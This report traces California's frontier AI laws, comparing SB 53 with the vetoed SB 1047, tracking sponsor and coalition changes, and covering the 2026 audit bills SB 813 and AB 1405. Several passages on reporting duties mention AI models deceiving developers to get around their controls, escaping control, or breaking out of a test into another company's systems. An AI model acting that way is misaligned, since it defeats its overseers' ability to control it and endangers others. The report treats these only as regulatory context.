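At first, Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute. In July he added safety disclosures, based partly on a June report by the expert working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The Senate had passed the early version 37–0 in May, and the Assembly passed the final one on September 12, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

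The SB 53 column below comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a September 11 hearing.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or of costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
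| Main duties | Follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then up to 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
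| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| CalCompute | A plan, once the Legislature funds it | The same |
| Large cloud customers | Providers must check and record them | No rule |

SB 1047 would have required companies to be careful, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain their precautions and sets no standard for how good those precautions must be.

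Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 would have allowed financial penalties only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat, but they could have been at least ten times as large. If the company instead promises only a weak test and carries it out, it has probably complied with SB 53, but under SB 1047 the Attorney General could still have argued that it had not taken reasonable care.

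SB 53 also covers a narrower set of disasters than SB 1047. It addresses "catastrophic risk," defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. If a hacker used a model as a tool to black out a city, SB 1047 could have applied, but SB 53 probably would not.

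Some parts of SB 53 were new. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and members of the public can report incidents. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also leaves any change in the computing threshold to lawmakers, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, whereas SB 1047 left it to a state agency. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed this advice among the law's main features, and it partly answers his argument in the veto message that AI rules had to keep pace with the technology.

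### Why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was missing

Economic Security California Action and Encode, as Encode Justice now usually called itself, returned as sponsors. The Secure AI Project, another safety-focused group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The Fund did not register support in July or September.

The committee papers do not explain why the sponsors changed, but they show that the Action Fund did not quit over the late amendments that weakened the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already listed the three new sponsors when SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute.

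Part of the reason may be that Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund throughout the fight over SB 1047, went to work for Encode after the veto. The sponsors may also have wanted to avoid another argument about effective altruism, since critics had aimed that charge mainly at the Center. This is a guess, and the Center may have chosen other work.

Committee staff still drew on the Center for AI Safety's work in their September analysis. They quoted a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks, on how persuasive AI could damage democracy, and cited the Center's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

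### Who joined, moved or stayed away

The July positions below come from an earlier analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the July 16 hearing. A dash means the group is not on the list. The 2024 column also includes positions from letters and public statements.

| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
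|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | — | — |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | — | Support |
| SEIU California | Support | Support | Support |
| Ironworkers' district council | Support | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Support | — | Support |
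| SAG-AFTRA | Support | — | — |
| National Organization for Women | Support | — | — |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | — | — |
| ParentsTogether Action | Support | — | Support |
| TechEquity | Welcomed its passage | Support | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| Transparency Coalition | Thought the final version weak | — | Support |
| EFF | Support if amended, then opposed | — | — |
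| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

The July list of SB 53's supporters has 40 entries and the September list has 56. Encode appears three times on each under slightly different names, so the correct totals are 38 and 54. The July total is close to that for SB 1047, which had about 40 registered supporters at each of its two hearings.

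The mix of supporters changed more than the number. Companies and investors made up about half of SB 1047's registered supporters, but only about eight of SB 53's 54 supporters in September. Much of the share they lost went to groups concerned with children, privacy and the power of technology companies, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California.

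Oakland Privacy's position changed the most clearly. It was already supporting SB 53 in the spring, before Wiener added the safety disclosures, and it continued to support the bill afterward. SB 53 also removed the cause of EFF's worry about cloud customers' records, which Oakland Privacy may have shared.

The Transparency Coalition's support is more surprising, because its founders had thought SB 1047's enforcement too weak, and SB 53 has smaller penalties and no audits. The group probably backed SB 53 because its main goal is openness and SB 53 is largely a disclosure law.

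EFF had more reason to like SB 53 than SB 1047. The first version came fairly close to the CalCompute bill EFF had asked for in 2024, and the final version had no rules on customer records. But the final version relied even more than SB 1047 on companies' own judgments and still focused mainly on catastrophes. EFF registered neither support nor opposition at the two hearings, which may mean it objected less or was busy with other bills.

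Other groups that had kept their distance from SB 1047 did the same with SB 53. The ACLU, the NAACP, the AI Now Institute, DAIR (Alex Hanna's institute), Mozilla, the Teamsters and the California Nurses Association are on neither list. SB 53 won over some harms-focused advocates, but there is no sign that it won over the researchers who had objected most strongly to talk of existential risk.

The lists probably miss some support. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* names the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, as a supporter, but the commission is not on the September list. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women backed SB 1047 only after it passed, so a list made before SB 53's final vote could have missed a similar late letter.

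Business groups still argued that lawmakers should deal with present harms instead. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms." TechEquity, which had lobbied for the 2024 bill against AI discrimination, supported SB 53. The Chamber also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that had been in SB 1047 but was not in the July text of SB 53.

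### What explains the wider support

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, and this fits the bill's opponents well. The California Chamber of Commerce softened its position and thanked Wiener for his amendments. The explanation fits the harms-focused groups less well, because the Transparency Coalition wanted stronger enforcement and TechEquity had asked for more regulation of AI. Those groups more likely joined because Wiener had removed particular clauses, or because the bill now concentrated on something they already wanted.

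The September amendments dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. By September 11, all the July supporters were still on the list and 16 more had joined. But the amendments were less than a week old, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The list may therefore partly reflect support for the earlier, stronger version.

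The governor's working group produced a report that supporters could all cite. The Secure AI Project and a coalition of technology equity groups based their July letter on it, matching the bill's disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections to the report's recommendations. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the report, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as the work of people worried about extinction.

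The report did not settle the argument. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted it too, because the experts had warned against rules that depend on a developer's size, and SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold. The final bill also lacks the independent audits that would have fit the experts' emphasis on outside evaluation. The report probably mattered most in winning over Newsom. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape SB 53's final amendments, whereas Wiener had complained that the office did not engage with him on SB 1047.

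Anthropic's backing can't explain most of the coalition, because all 40 entries on the July list were there before the company's name appeared. Anthropic's letter praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." That could reassure a governor worried about driving companies away, but it seems less likely to have persuaded SEIU or Oakland Privacy.

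The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws may have helped somewhat to bring the groups together. In May 2025 the U.S. House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups all fought the ban, and the Senate removed it from the bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have blocked rules on discrimination and deepfakes as well as catastrophes, so groups that had disagreed about SB 1047 shared an interest in defeating it. President Trump renewed the threat in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

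It is hard to show that this cooperation carried over to SB 53. Neither the Secure AI Project nor Anthropic mentioned the ban in the letters that committee staff quoted. Sixteen groups joined after the Senate had defeated the ban, although they could have expected another attempt to pass one.

A more ordinary explanation for the children's groups' support is that they had come to see AI companies as a danger to children, which gave them a reason to support almost any bill that made those companies more open. ParentsTogether Action had made a similar argument for SB 1047, but far more groups of this kind were involved in AI policy in 2025, when lawmakers were also considering bills on companion chatbots, including what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide.

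### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there is still little public evidence of how well it works. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The office's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's first advice on whom the law should cover are due then too.

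The definition of an incident will also limit what the summaries can show. If a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's computers, but nobody is hurt and the losses are small, the developer may not have to report it. The developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Illinois lawmakers had just passed a bill that largely copied SB 53 but added yearly audits, a requirement California lawmakers had dropped from SB 53 less than a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill.

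### The 2026 audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI, CIO Dive reported. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system in which approved private organizations assess AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Neither bill could take effect without the other, McNerney's office said.

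SB 813 divided the groups at first, but not over whether catastrophes or present harms mattered more. The 2025 version would have protected a company from most injury lawsuits if a private body had certified its AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those certifiers. Fathom's conflict of interest was more direct than the one critics had alleged over Hendrycks's company, because Fathom openly wanted the role.

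TechEquity Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy opposed that version together. They gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. If a private body had certified the AI, its developer would have escaped liability unless the developer had meant to shoot the plane down. The groups worried about discrimination and scams, and also about "additional catastrophic risks." Shielding developers from lawsuits would have weakened protection against both kinds of harm, so people could oppose it without agreeing on which was worse.

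The committee got McNerney to weaken the shield, and by June 2026 the bill no longer included it. Under the revised bill, an audit could count as evidence in a lawsuit but could not decide the case. The table shows where civil-society groups stood at each stage.

| Group | SB 53, September 2025 | SB 813, April 2025 | SB 813, July 2026 | AB 1405, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsor | — | Support if amended | — |
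| Secure AI Project | Sponsor | — | Support if amended | — |
| Oakland Privacy | Support | — | Support | Support |
| Transparency Coalition | Support | — | Support | Support |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | Support | — | Support | — |
| TechEquity Action | Support | Oppose | — | Support |
| Children's Advocacy Institute | Support | Oppose | — | — |
| California Initiative for Technology and Democracy | — | Oppose | — | Support |

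Encode and Oakland Privacy had reversed positions since 2024, and Encode now had conditions. It objected that the governor would appoint most members of the new commission that would set safety standards, and it wanted the Legislature to choose a meaningful share. McNerney agreed to let legislative leaders fill two seats, one for civil society and one for workers.

These positions predate the final text, which put the Government Operations Agency in charge, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Encode and the Secure AI Project may have supported that version. It passed 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

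AB 1405 divided the groups less. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, TechEquity Action argued that independent audits might have caught automated systems with error rates above 90 percent before they wrongly denied people unemployment benefits and health insurance. Oakland Privacy thought a registry would help companies find qualified auditors. Both groups were concerned with present harms, but a registry could also help a state that later wanted audits for catastrophic risk. Trade groups opposed the bill, partly because they thought AI auditing was too immature.

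The registry does not have to open until 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026.
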